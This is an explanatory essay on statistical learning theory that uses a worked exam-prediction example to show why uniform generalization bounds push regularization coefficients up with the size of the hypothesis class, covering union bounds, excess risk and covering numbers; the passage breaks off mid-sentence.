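# Why uniform generalization bounds make regularization coefficients grow with the hypothesis class, and when the result is too large

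## Risk, empirical risk and the regularization coefficient

Regularization is a standard way in statistics and machine learning to keep a prediction rule from fitting its training data too closely. The learning method picks the rule with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty, rather than the smallest training error alone, and the penalty is larger for rules that are in some sense riskier. The regularization coefficient is the weight given to the penalty. If it is too small, the method fits noise in the sample, and if it is too large, the method misses real patterns.

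Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from a sample predict new cases, offers one way to set this number. The coefficient should be large enough that, with high probability, the training error plus the penalty is at least the error on new data for every rule the method could pick. Yabe and Maehara (2019) point out in *Empirical Hypothesis Space Reduction* that such a coefficient has to grow with the size of the set of rules and is too large to be practical in high-dimensional problems.

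### A small prediction problem

Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) describes a lecturer who wants to use a student's average grade on the home assignments to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The lecturer has the records of n earlier students, each with an average grade on a 100-point scale and a pass or a fail. In this example, a prediction rule, or hypothesis, h predicts a pass for averages above a threshold and a fail for those below it. Whole-number thresholds from 0 to 100 give 101 hypotheses, which together form the hypothesis class, H.

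A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Other applications need other loss functions, as in Seldin's fire-alarm example, where a missed fire means losing a house and a false alarm means a call to the fire brigade. Zero-one loss is enough for the exam example. The true risk L(h) is the expected loss of h on a new student. The empirical risk L_n(h) is the average loss of h on the n students in the records. If a threshold of 55 gets 140 of 1,000 earlier students wrong, its empirical risk is 0.14. Its true risk is unknown because nobody knows the distribution from which students come.

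To connect empirical risk to risk, we assume that the students in the records are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that future students come from the same distribution. If next year's exam is harder, none of the guarantees below apply.

Empirical risk minimization, the obvious way to learn, picks the hypothesis in H with the lowest L_n(h). With 101 thresholds and 1,000 students, this is fairly safe. But if the lecturer suspects that late assignments matter more than early ones, they may instead treat each student as a point in five-dimensional space, with one dimension per assignment, and separate likely passes from likely fails with a hyperplane. This new class contains better rules than any threshold on the average score, but it also offers many more ways to fit the quirks of these particular students.

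Seldin gives an extreme example of this, in which the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day, so there is nothing to learn. Suppose there are 2n students, the records cover n of them, and H contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some hypothesis in H fits the records perfectly, with empirical risk zero. But at least half of the students are not in the records, and its predictions for them are no better than chance, so its expected true risk is at least 1/4. This is overfitting, which Bousquet (2003), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describes as "artificially good agreement with the data".

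One cure is to use a smaller class. Regularization keeps the large class and expresses a preference within it. A regularizer r(h) attaches a non-negative number to each hypothesis, for instance the norm (the length) of its vector of weights, or the standard deviation of its loss from one example to the next. The method then minimizes

L_n(h) + (λ/√n) r(h),

where λ ≥ 0 is the coefficient. At λ = 0 this is plain empirical risk minimization. As λ grows, the choice drifts towards hypotheses with a small r(h), whatever the records show.

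### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

How far can L_n(h) lie below L(h)? For a single hypothesis that the lecturer settled on before opening the records, the answer is classical. Each student contributes a loss of 0 or 1 with mean L(h), so estimating L(h) is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, covers any loss between 0 and 1. The probability that L(h) exceeds L_n(h) by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ, the probability of failure one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives the usual form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

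L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039. So if the lecturer had fixed the threshold of 55 in advance and it made 140 errors in 1,000, we could say with 95 percent confidence that its true risk is at most 0.179. Four times as many students would halve the margin. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the margin only to 0.059, because δ enters through a logarithm.

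The inequality requires no knowledge of the distribution or of how h works. Since L(h) is a fixed number, the random quantity is L_n(h). The inequality therefore means that in at least 95 percent of samples of 1,000 students, the empirical risk of this one rule is no more than 0.039 below its risk. The remaining samples understate the risk by more than that, and the lecturer cannot tell from the records whether the sample at hand is one of them.

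### A hypothesis chosen on the same data

Suppose we replace the thresholds with 1,000 rules that ignore grades, each of which in effect tosses its own fair coin for every student. Every rule then has a true risk of 0.5. The chance that a given rule errs on 461 or fewer of 1,000 students, and so looks better than it is by more than Hoeffding's margin, is about 0.7 percent, well within the 5 percent that the inequality allows. But among 1,000 such rules, about seven can be expected to do this, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.9 percent. Even with only 100 rules, that chance is slightly more than half. The best of the 1,000 rules will typically err on about 449 students. A lecturer who picked that rule for its low error, then applied the inequality without accounting for that selection, would conclude with 95 percent confidence that its true risk is below 0.49, although it is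 0.5, and would make this kind of error nearly every time.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of the thousand rules separately, but it does not cover the rule that did best, because which rule that is depends on the sample. Bousquet explains that each hypothesis has its own set of good samples, on which the inequality holds, and that these sets differ between hypotheses. On the observed sample, only some hypotheses satisfy the inequality, and a search for the lowest empirical risk favours those that do not. For any sample, a rich enough class contains a function that is right on every training example and wrong everywhere else, so its empirical risk is 0 and its true risk is 1, the largest possible gap.

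Seldin also explains this by noting that, under a fixed rule, a student in the records and a new student are interchangeable. I find this the clearest explanation in words, though it is less exact.

Swapping a training record for a new one doesn't change a rule that was fixed in advance. But if the training records were used to choose the rule, a swap may change which rule is chosen, so those records are no longer typical of the ones the chosen rule will be applied to. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, traced overfitting and two other known faults of learning algorithms to this single mechanism, in which an algorithm scores many items, keeps the one with the highest score, and doesn't adjust for how many it scored.

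The chance that some rule looks better on the sample than it really is depends on how much the rules differ, as well as on how many there are. Thresholds of 55 and 56 disagree only about students whose averages lie between them, so when one looks better than it is, the other nearly always does too. A hundred neighbouring thresholds are therefore far less likely than a hundred independent coins to include one that does well by luck.

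Statisticians call the gap between training error and test error "optimism", a term that Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, credits to Bradley Efron's 1986 work. For squared loss, Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, derive an exact formula for the expected optimism when the training and test sets share the same inputs and differ only in their noise. It is (2/n) times the sum, over the training examples, of the covariance between the observed outcome y_i and the fitted value at that point. If a rule is fixed in advance, its predictions don't depend on the outcomes, so the covariances are zero and it has no optimism on average. For linear regression with p coefficients and noise variance σ², the formula gives 2σ²p/n. With 1,000 examples, the expected optimism is a negligible hundredth of the noise variance for five coefficients,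 but equals the noise variance for 500.

### Certifying and selecting

A penalty can correct for optimism in two senses, which *Methodology* (Sheldon, 2014) distinguishes with two stories about the US Postal Service. The service uses a classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 9s and pays a dollar for every mistake. It needs to know how many mistakes the classifier will make so that it can budget for next year, and which value of λ leads to the fewest so that it can improve the classifier. Budgeting requires a certificate, a numerical upper limit on the true risk of the chosen hypothesis, computed from the training data. Choosing λ requires only a good ranking of the candidate values. A natural measure of success for that choice is excess risk, the true risk of the chosen hypothesis minus the lowest true risk in the class.

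Bousquet distinguishes error bounds, in which the risk of the chosen function is at most its empirical risk plus a margin, from relative bounds, in which it is at most the risk of the best function in the class plus a margin. Only an error bound gives a numerical limit on the risk, because the risk of the best function is unknown. A relative bound can still guarantee that the method chooses a function whose risk is close to the best in the class.

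Adding 0.05 to every hypothesis's empirical risk may turn a false certificate into a true one, yet it has no effect on which hypothesis comes out lowest. Conversely, Tibshirani and Wasserman observe that an error curve with the right shape but the wrong height would still serve for selection. (Training error, they add, almost always has both wrong.) A coefficient is more awkward than a constant, because λ multiplies a regularizer that differs between hypotheses, and so changing it moves the height and the ranking together. Take two rules for the exam problem, with invented numbers and n = 1,000:

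| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Regularizer r(h) | 4 | 1 |
| True risk | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Penalized sum at λ = 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Penalized sum at λ = 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

For the penalized sum to reach the true risk of both rules, λ must be about 0.95. At that value the method picks rule B, and the certificate of 0.17 is correct, but rule A has the lower true risk. Both empirical risks are 0.03 too low, yet the regularizer is four times as large for A as for B. At λ = 0.32 the method picks A, but the sum for B falls below B's true risk. The sums are then no longer upper bounds across the class, so a lecturer who cannot see the true-risk row cannot justify treating A's 0.14 as a certificate.

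Estimating risk and selecting a model are related. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (2000), in *Model selection and error estimation*, showed that any good estimate of error can serve as a penalty, and that better estimates make better penalties. But the survey *Cross-validation* (2017) reports that in experiments the best procedure for selection is not always the best estimator of risk, a finding it credits to Breiman and Spector (1992). Cross-validation repeatedly fits a rule on part of the data and scores it on the rest. Lei describes results in which it estimates risk consistently, provided that small changes to the data do not much alter the fitted rule. Yet in simple linear regression, the probability that its usual forms choose a slightly overfitted model over the correct one can stay above zero as the data grow, because the difference between the two models' risks is too small to detect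 through the noise in the scores.

Using the same data to choose λ and to estimate the resulting error also makes the estimate optimistic. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that an error estimate can be unbiased at every fixed value of a tuning parameter and still be too low, on average, at the value that minimizes it. This is the same effect as in the coin example, with candidate values of λ in place of rules.

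### The scale of λ

The values 0.32 and 0.95 can be interpreted only together with the factor 1/√n that multiplies them. This factor, which is Yabe and Maehara's convention, matches the rate at which sampling error shrinks, so a penalty with constant λ also shrinks as n grows. For example, Hoeffding's margin for a single hypothesis is a penalty with r(h) = 1 and λ = √(ln(1/δ)/2), which is about 1.22 at δ = 0.05 for every n.

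Other authors scale the penalty differently. Bousquet writes the objective as R_n(g) + λ‖g‖², where R_n is the empirical risk and λ is not divided by √n. Tibshirani and Wasserman's formula for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, corresponds to a sum of squared errors rather than an average. With the squared norm as regularizer in all three, λ = 1 in the √n convention at n = 1,000 is the same penalty as 0.032 in Bousquet's and 31.6 in the ridge formula. At n = 4,000 the equivalents are 0.016 and 63.2, so as n grows, the coefficient for the same penalty rule stays constant in the √n convention, falls in Bousquet's and rises in the ridge formula. Some papers also penalize the norm and others its square, and no rescaling of λ makes these penalties equal for all hypotheses. Throughout, λ is the weight in L_n(h) + (λ/√n) r(h), except beside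 a source's own formula.

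## The argument from a uniform upper bound to a penalty weight

In the exam problem, λ had to reach about 0.95 before the penalized sum was at least the true risk of both rule A and rule B, and at that value the method picked the worse rule. The argument for such a coefficient is short and ends in a guarantee on excess risk. The guarantee is correct, but a smaller coefficient may still choose a better rule.

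### From the bound to the excess risk

Write h* for the hypothesis with the lowest true risk in H, and ĥ for the one the method chooses. The argument has three premises:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + (λ/√n) r(h) + β for every h in H at once.
2. The method minimizes the right side of this inequality, so ĥ is the hypothesis at which it is lowest.
3. At h*, the right side is not far above L(h*).

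The term β ≥ 0 is the same for every hypothesis, so minimizing the right side is the same as minimizing L_n(h) + (λ/√n) r(h). It usually collects small error terms. Yabe and Maehara define a uniform bound as a pair of such numbers, one that multiplies the regularizer and one that is added separately. Their version is two-sided, so it also limits how far L_n(h) can lie above L(h).

The argument needs the third premise to give a meaningful guarantee. With a λ of one million, the uniform bound holds for almost any regularizer and the method can still minimize the sum, but the guarantee is vacuous.

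On a sample where the two-sided bound holds, the premises combine as follows:

L(ĥ) ≤ L_n(ĥ) + (λ/√n) r(ĥ) + β  (the uniform bound, applied to ĥ)

≤ L_n(h*) + (λ/√n) r(h*) + β  (ĥ has the lowest sum, so h* cannot have a lower one)

≤ L(h*) + 2(λ/√n) r(h*) + 2β  (the other side of the bound, applied to h*).

Subtracting L(h*) gives the excess-risk inequality:

L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ 2(λ/√n) r(h*) + 2β.

The penalty at h* enters in the second line because the comparison between ĥ and h* includes each hypothesis's penalty. It enters again in the third line because h* may perform worse on this sample than on the underlying distribution. The penalty at ĥ does not appear in the final bound, so a very large r(h) weakens the guarantee only if h is the best hypothesis in the class.

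When λ = 0.95 and β = 0, the best rule is A and the chosen rule is B. The first two lines become 0.17 ≤ 0.17 ≤ 0.22. The excess risk is 0.17 − 0.13 = 0.04, while the inequality allows up to 0.24, which is twice A's penalty of 0.12.

Part of that slack is avoidable. The distribution determines h* before anyone draws a sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis applies to it. With probability at least 1 − δ′, L_n(h*) is above L(h*) by no more than √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)), however large the class is. Using this in the third line gives

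L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ (λ/√n) r(h*) + β + √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. The coefficient, and with it the size of the class, now enters once. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, take this route for a penalty based on the standard deviation of the loss. They spend a third of δ on the uniform bound and the rest on two inequalities for h* alone. The second of these is necessary because their regularizer also varies with the sample.

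If the guarantee is for the average over samples, the second penalty vanishes, because the mean of L_n(h*) is exactly L(h*). The bound on expected risk in Bartlett and colleagues therefore contains the expected penalty only once, plus a small remainder. But *Fast Rates for Estimation Error and Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection* (2008) describes the version with twice the penalty as well known, for penalties that bound the largest gap between empirical and true risk.

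All of these probabilities describe the procedure before the sample is drawn. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, warns that they do not by themselves entail that a rule chosen on a particular sample probably has a low true risk. Reaching that conclusion takes a further argument. One option, in the style of Ronald Fisher, is that either the bound holds or something exceptional has happened. Another, in the style of Jerzy Neyman, is that someone who always acts on such bounds will be wrong only a small fraction of the time.

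### The smallest valid coefficient

Nothing so far fixes λ, beyond the requirement that the uniform bound hold. On a given sample, a single hypothesis with r(h) > 0 satisfies the bound exactly when λ is at least √n (L(h) − L_n(h) − β)/r(h). The whole class satisfies it exactly when λ is at least

T = sup over h in H of √n (L(h) − L_n(h) − β)/r(h),

with the ratio taken as zero where it is negative. For rule A the ratio is √1,000 × 0.03/4, or 0.24, and for rule B it is 0.95. The gaps are equal, so B, with the smaller regularizer, determines T. If r(h) = 0, no coefficient can help, and the ratio counts as infinite when L(h) − L_n(h) exceeds β and as zero otherwise.

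T varies from sample to sample. The bound holds for every hypothesis exactly when T ≤ λ, so λ is valid at confidence 1 − δ exactly when P(T ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − δ. The smallest such λ is, by definition, the (1 − δ) quantile of T. If T is infinite with probability greater than δ, no finite coefficient is valid. The formula also covers regularizers that depend on the data, since T is computed from the values of r(h) on each sample.

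The smallest valid λ therefore cannot fall when the class grows or when the required confidence rises. Suppose H′ contains H, and the regularizer and β stay the same on the hypotheses they share. On every sample, the supremum over H′ is at least the supremum over H, so any λ that is valid for H′ is also valid for H. If the class stays fixed and δ falls to δ′, any λ with P(T ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − δ′ also satisfies P(T ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − δ.

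The exact quantile always has these properties, but a formula that bounds it from above might not. Yabe and Maehara therefore include the first property in their definitions by requiring that the coefficient they compute for a subset never exceed the coefficient for a set that contains it.

Enlarging the hypothesis class cannot lower the smallest valid λ, but it doesn't always raise it, as the coin-tossing rules from the previous section show. Let r(h) = 1 for every rule, with β = 0, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The smallest valid λ is about 0.82 for a single coin and about 1.93 for 1,000 independent coins. For 1,000 copies of the same coin it is still 0.82, because all the ratios are equal and their supremum is the same as for one coin. Near-copies can raise it only slightly. If a new hypothesis has a loss within ε of an old one's on every example, and its regularizer is at least as large, adding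 it raises T by at most 2ε√n/r(h).

Adding hypotheses with heavy penalties can also leave λ unchanged. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the gap L(h) − L_n(h) is at most 1, so the ratio for h is at most √n/r(h). For the 1,000 independent coins, any hypothesis with r(h) ≥ 17 has a ratio below 1.93 on every sample. Adding even infinitely many such hypotheses would leave the smallest valid coefficient at 1.93. A small class with light penalties can therefore require a larger λ than a huge class in which most penalties are heavy.

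λ also trades off against β. A larger β lowers every ratio and so permits a smaller λ, and once β is at least the largest gap in the class, λ = 0 is valid. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) presents the uniform-convergence argument for regularized learning in a form close to this. Because ĥ minimizes the regularized objective, it fits the sample nearly as well as h*. Uniform convergence ensures that empirical and true risk differ by at most some β for every hypothesis. The excess risk is therefore at most (λ/√n) r(h*) + 2β for any λ ≥ 0. This bound is smallest at λ = 0, so in this form the argument gives no reason to regularize. It requires a large λ only when the term with r(h) has to cover the gaps.

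Nobody can compute the quantile in a real problem, because T contains the unknown true risks. The theory replaces it with an upper bound that holds for every distribution, usually obtained from a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of the hypotheses, or from a covering number. This upper bound can be much too large even when a small λ would satisfy the uniform requirement. For 1,000 coin rules, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gives λ = √(ln(1,000/0.05)/2), about 2.23. That is 15 percent more than the 1.93 required for independent coins, but almost three times the 0.82 required for copies of one coin.

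### When every hypothesis gets the same margin

In the coin example λ rises with the number of independent rules, yet it has no influence on which rule the method picks. The reason is that r(h) = 1 throughout. Maurer and Pontil state the standard result for a finite class of |H| hypotheses with losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √(ln(|H|/δ)/(2n)).

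In the notation used here, r(h) = 1, β = 0 and λ = √(ln(|H|/δ)/2). The margin is the same for all hypotheses, which Maurer and Pontil describe as "a uniformly blurred view of the hypothesis class". Sterkenburg derives empirical risk minimization from this case, because minimizing an upper bound on true risk reduces to minimizing the empirical risk when the error term is the same for every hypothesis. If ε is the common margin, the excess-risk inequality becomes L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ 2ε.

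For the 101 exam thresholds, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, λ is 1.95 and the margin is 0.062. If the threshold of 55 has the lowest empirical risk, at 0.14, the certificate is 0.202. If the lecturer had instead started from a list of a million rules, and the threshold of 55 still had the lowest empirical risk, λ would be 2.90 and the certificate 0.232. The larger λ raises the certificate by 0.03 but doesn't affect which rule is chosen. Extra rules can change the choice only by fitting the records better.

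A large coefficient gives little protection in the birthday example. With 1,000 students in the records and 1,000 outside them, the class has 2^2,000 members, so the formula gives λ of about 26 and a margin of 0.83. The method still chooses a rule that has memorized the records. The lecturer can tell from the certificate of 0.83 that the rule may be worthless, but the certificate doesn't help the method find a better one.

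Class size affects selection through λ only if λ multiplies a quantity that differs between hypotheses. If rules A and B have the same regularizer value, A is selected at every λ because its empirical risk is 0.04 lower. With the original values of 4 for A and 1 for B, each increase of 0.01 in λ/√n raises A's penalized risk by 0.03 relative to B's, and B is selected once λ exceeds 0.42. A union bound over a larger class that raises λ from 0.3 to 0.5 would then reverse the choice, even if A and B are unchanged and none of the added rules is a serious candidate. Structural risk minimization makes class size affect selection in another way, by giving different margins to different parts of the class.

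### What a good choice requires

The uniform bound covers every hypothesis, but the derivation applied it to only two. To see what selection depends on, let

s(h) = (λ/√n) r(h) − (L(h) − L_n(h))

be the surplus of the penalty over the gap it is meant to cover. A uniform bound with β = 0 means that s(h) ≥ 0 for every h. Since the penalized sum equals L(h) + s(h), and ĥ has the lowest sum,

L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ s(h*) − s(ĥ).

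This holds on every sample and requires no condition on the rest of the class. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (Arlot, 2019), a survey of ways to set the constant in front of a penalty, uses the same comparison for least-squares regression. Its "ideal penalty" equals the gap, up to a constant shared by all models, and the risk of the chosen model depends on how far the actual penalty is from this ideal.

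The surpluses of A and B explain their ranking:

| λ | Surplus of A | Surplus of B | Chosen rule | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 | A | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.02 | A | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.00 | B | 0.04 |

At λ = 0 both penalties fall short by the same amount, so the method chooses the better rule, A, even though the bound fails for both rules. At λ = 0.32 the bound fails only for B, and the method still chooses A. At λ = 0.95 the surplus in A's penalty is 0.09 larger than the surplus in B's, which outweighs A's advantage of 0.04 in true risk, so the method chooses B. On this sample, the method chooses the worse rule at every valid coefficient. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that this can happen.

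A certificate needs the bound to hold at ĥ in absolute terms, but selection is not harmed by a shortfall at ĥ if h* has the same shortfall. This common shift can even be random. In an example from the survey *Cross-validation*, adding the same random number to every candidate's estimated risk leaves the selection unchanged. Arlot and Lerasle (2012), in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation*, conclude that a criterion should order pairs of models correctly as often as possible and make its mistakes mainly between models whose risks are nearly equal.

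In least-squares regression, a penalty can select a good model without giving a uniform upper bound on error. Suppose there are n observations at fixed inputs, the noise has variance σ², and each candidate model has some dimension D. A penalty of 2σ²D/n equals the expected optimism, so training error plus the penalty matches the error on fresh outcomes on average, but falls below it in roughly half of all samples, far too often for a 95 percent upper bound. Yet Arlot proves that, with Gaussian noise and a number of models that grows no faster than a power of n, a coefficient close to 2σ² on D/n gives a risk of at most the best candidate's risk times a factor close to one, plus a term of order log(n)/n. The same theorem shows that when the coefficient is clearly below σ², the method selects a model whose dimension is at least 0.9n and overfits badly.

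*Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2007), a comment on Vladimir Koltchinskii's work on penalties derived from risk bounds, argues that such a bound can be far above the actual excess risk, and that a criterion built on it may then choose an inaccurate model, especially in small samples. The surplus inequality shows how this can happen. Looseness shared by all hypotheses cancels, but if the bound is looser at h* than at its rivals, the criterion may choose one of them instead.

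A bound on every hypothesis is still useful because it covers ĥ, whichever hypothesis that turns out to be, but weaker conditions also suffice. When Bartlett and colleagues choose among several classes, their theorem requires an upper bound on the true risk only for the one candidate the method picks from each class. An additional penalty of √(ln k/m) for the k-th class, where m measures the precision of the error estimates, accounts for the comparison between candidates. For a penalty on whole classes, *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties* likewise requires a tight bound on estimation error, which is the excess risk within a class, rather than on the largest gap in the class.

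In binary classification, a class is learnable under every distribution only if uniform convergence holds under every distribution, meaning that the largest gap in the class shrinks to zero as n grows. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) points out that this result concerns the whole range of distributions. It does not imply that uniform convergence explains why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution, or that the coefficient derived from it is the right one in that case.

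Outside classification and standard regression, learning does not even require the largest gap between empirical and true risk to shrink. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) studies problems with a convex loss over a bounded, infinite-dimensional set of hypotheses. The largest gap need not shrink in these problems, and minimizing the empirical risk alone can fail, but a regularized method learns all of them. If the regularizer is bounded and β shrinks to zero, any coefficient that covered a gap of constant size would have to grow at least in proportion to √n, so the penalty would never fade. Regularization must therefore succeed there for another reason. In *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues identify stability as the property that is both necessary and sufficient for learning in this wider setting. Roughly, a method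 is stable if its performance changes little when a single training example changes.

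## Covering numbers and confidence levels

A usable coefficient must come from an upper bound on the smallest valid λ. The simplest such bound, the union bound, requires a finite list of hypotheses. Most of the theory in this area is about replacing an infinite class with a short finite list.

### The union bound

Suppose the class has K hypotheses, and the lecturer wrote them all down before opening the records. By Hoeffding's inequality, each hypothesis exceeds a margin of ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that at least one hypothesis exceeds the margin is at most K exp(−2nε²). To keep this bound at δ, we allow each hypothesis a failure probability of δ/K. Solving exp(−2nε²) = δ/K for ε gives the margin already stated for a finite class, with λ = √(ln(K/δ)/2).

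This bound differs from the bound for a single hypothesis only in replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ) = ln K + ln(1/δ). The hypotheses' shares of δ can be unequal as long as they add up to δ, and structural risk minimization gives larger shares to favoured hypotheses.

Adding probabilities counts a sample twice if two hypotheses fail on it, but this hardly matters when the hypotheses are independent. Van Handel (2016), in *Probability in High Dimension*, shows that the chance of at least one of several independent events is at least 63 percent of the sum of their probabilities, as long as the sum is at most one. When the sum is small, the two are much closer. For example, a thousand independent events with probability 0.00005 each have a sum of 0.05, and the chance of at least one is 0.049. For the 1,000 fair coins of the earlier sections, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gave a λ of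 2.23, although 1.93 was enough. The entire excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, since the union bound also gives 1.93 when used with the exact binomial probability for each coin.

Van Handel shows that the expected maximum of K variables is at most σ√(2 ln K) if their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the variables are independent Gaussians, the ratio of the maximum to this bound tends to one as K grows. The expected maximum grows slowly, from 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 independent Gaussians to 4.86 for a million. A loss between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so √n times the gap between true and empirical risk does too. Setting σ = 1/2 in the bound gives √(ln K/2), which is λ without the contribution from δ.

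For copies or near-copies of one hypothesis, the largest deviation grows little or not at all, but ln K is the same as for independent hypotheses. Real collections of hypotheses lie between these extremes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the pictures, compared with 62 percent if their mistakes were independent. With 50,000 test pictures and typical accuracy, the plain union bound guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the accuracy estimates of up to 257,397 models are all within one percentage point of the true values. Mania and colleagues improved on this by counting in full only the chance that one reference model's estimate is off by close to one point or more. For every other model,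 they counted only the chance that its estimate is off by more than one point while the reference model's is not close to that. This raised the number of models allowed about fourfold.

For a fixed number of models, a factor of four in K would lower λ by only roughly 5 percent, because ln 4 is only 1.4. Mania and colleagues also calculated the limit under the assumption that every picture is either easy, so that all models classify it correctly, or hard, so that the models err independently. The limit would then be about 100 million models, equivalent to a λ roughly a fifth smaller, but they found that ImageNet models do not quite satisfy this assumption. Moderate similarity between models therefore does little to reduce the coefficient. A large reduction requires hypotheses that are almost identical, and an infinite class such as a continuous range of weights contains many of these.

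### From a finite list to a continuous class

If a rule has even one continuous parameter, K is infinite and the union bound gives no limit. Van Handel explains that this problem can be avoided when the gap changes continuously with the hypothesis. Hypotheses that lie close together then have strongly dependent gaps, so one can apply the union bound to a finite set of well-separated hypotheses and use continuity to bound the gaps of the rest.

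The exact definition of a covering number requires a distance between hypotheses, such as the Euclidean distance between their weight vectors. An ε-net is a finite set of hypotheses such that every h in H lies within ε of one of them. The covering number N(ε, H) is the size of the smallest ε-net. In *Some Theoretical Results Concerning the Convergence of Compositions of Regularized Linear Functions*, Zhang traces the idea to Andrei Kolmogorov's work in the 1950s.

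To move from the net to the whole class, we need to know how much the loss can change between neighbours. A loss is Lipschitz with constant c if the losses of h and h₀ on any example differ by at most c times the distance between h and h₀. If h₀ is the member of the net nearest to h, both the true risks and the empirical risks of the two hypotheses then differ by at most cε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the union bound holds for every member of the net, and so for every h in H

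L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + cε

≤ L_n(h₀) + √(ln(N(ε, H)/δ)/(2n)) + cε

≤ L_n(h) + √(ln(N(ε, H)/δ)/(2n)) + 2cε.

At a precision of ε = 1/n, the last term is 2c/n, which is small compared with a margin of order 1/√n and can be absorbed into β. The coefficient is then λ = √(ln(N(1/n, H)/δ)/2), with the covering number in place of K.

Let H be a ball of radius B in d dimensions, where each hypothesis is a vector of d weights with length at most B. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, bounds the covering number by comparing volumes. We first place points in the unit ball, each more than ε from all the others, until no more fit. Every point in the ball is then within ε of one of these points, so they form an ε-net. Balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Since volume in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, there are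 at most (2/ε + 1)^d points, which is no more than (3/ε)^d when ε ≤ 1. Conversely, the balls of radius ε around the points of any ε-net cover the unit ball, so their total volume is at least that of the unit ball, and the net must have at least (1/ε)^d points.

Covering a ball of radius B to precision 1/n is the same problem as covering the unit ball to precision 1/(Bn). Hence, whenever Bn ≥ 1,

d ln(Bn) ≤ ln N(1/n, H) ≤ d ln(3Bn).

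For fixed B, the coefficient therefore grows like √(d ln n). The lower limit shows that a more careful count at this precision would not reduce it much. With B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the upper limit gives a λ of about 7.3 for ten weights and 22.7 for a hundred, compared with 1.22 for a single hypothesis. The margins for ten and a hundred weights are 0.07 and 0.23.

Yabe and Maehara derive a similar coefficient, √(2 ln(2n N(1/n, H)/δ)), when the regularizer is the standard deviation of the loss. It has an extra factor of 2n because their bound is two-sided and may fail with probability at most δ/n. At n = 10,000, this factor adds 9.9 to the logarithm, about as much as adding another weight to the model.

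In their introduction, Yabe and Maehara describe λ as proportional to the logarithm of the covering number, but their formulas use the square root of that logarithm. Doubling d therefore raises λ by about 41 percent. The number of examples needed for a given margin grows roughly in proportion to d, because the margin is λ/√n and the required n is therefore proportional to λ². If the log covering number is d ln n, a margin of 0.05 takes about 249,000 examples for a hundred weights and 528,000 for two hundred. Zhang calls linear dependence of the log covering number on d "the standard situation" and derives bounds that avoid it by limiting norms instead.

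The d in these formulas is the dimension of the hypothesis set, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates that describe each hypothesis. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives the typical case of a smooth, bounded d-dimensional surface, whose log covering number grows like d ln(1/ε) even if the surface lies in a space with many more dimensions.

The choice ε = 1/n is convenient but finer than necessary. A coarser net has fewer members but a larger approximation error, and van Handel's version of the bound uses the ε that best balances the two. For a hundred weights with c = B = 1 and n = 10,000, the best ε is about 0.007 rather than 0.0001, which reduces the total margin from 0.23 to 0.19.

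### Covers measured on the sample

Zero-one loss is not Lipschitz. If the lecturer moves the exam threshold from 55 to 55.001, the loss on a student whose average lies between the two values changes from 0 to 1, and an even smaller move could change it just as much. But the two thresholds agree on everyone else, and probably on every student in the records. This suggests measuring the distance between hypotheses by their losses on the examples rather than by their parameters.

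Maurer and Pontil measure the distance between two hypotheses by their largest difference in loss on any example in the sample, and use the largest covering number over all samples of the given size. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) uses the root-mean-square difference instead. This never requires a larger net, because two hypotheses within ε of each other can still differ by more than ε on a few examples.

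Such a net depends on the data, and so the union bound does not apply to it directly, for the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a rule chosen on the records. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem around 1970 with an imaginary second sample:

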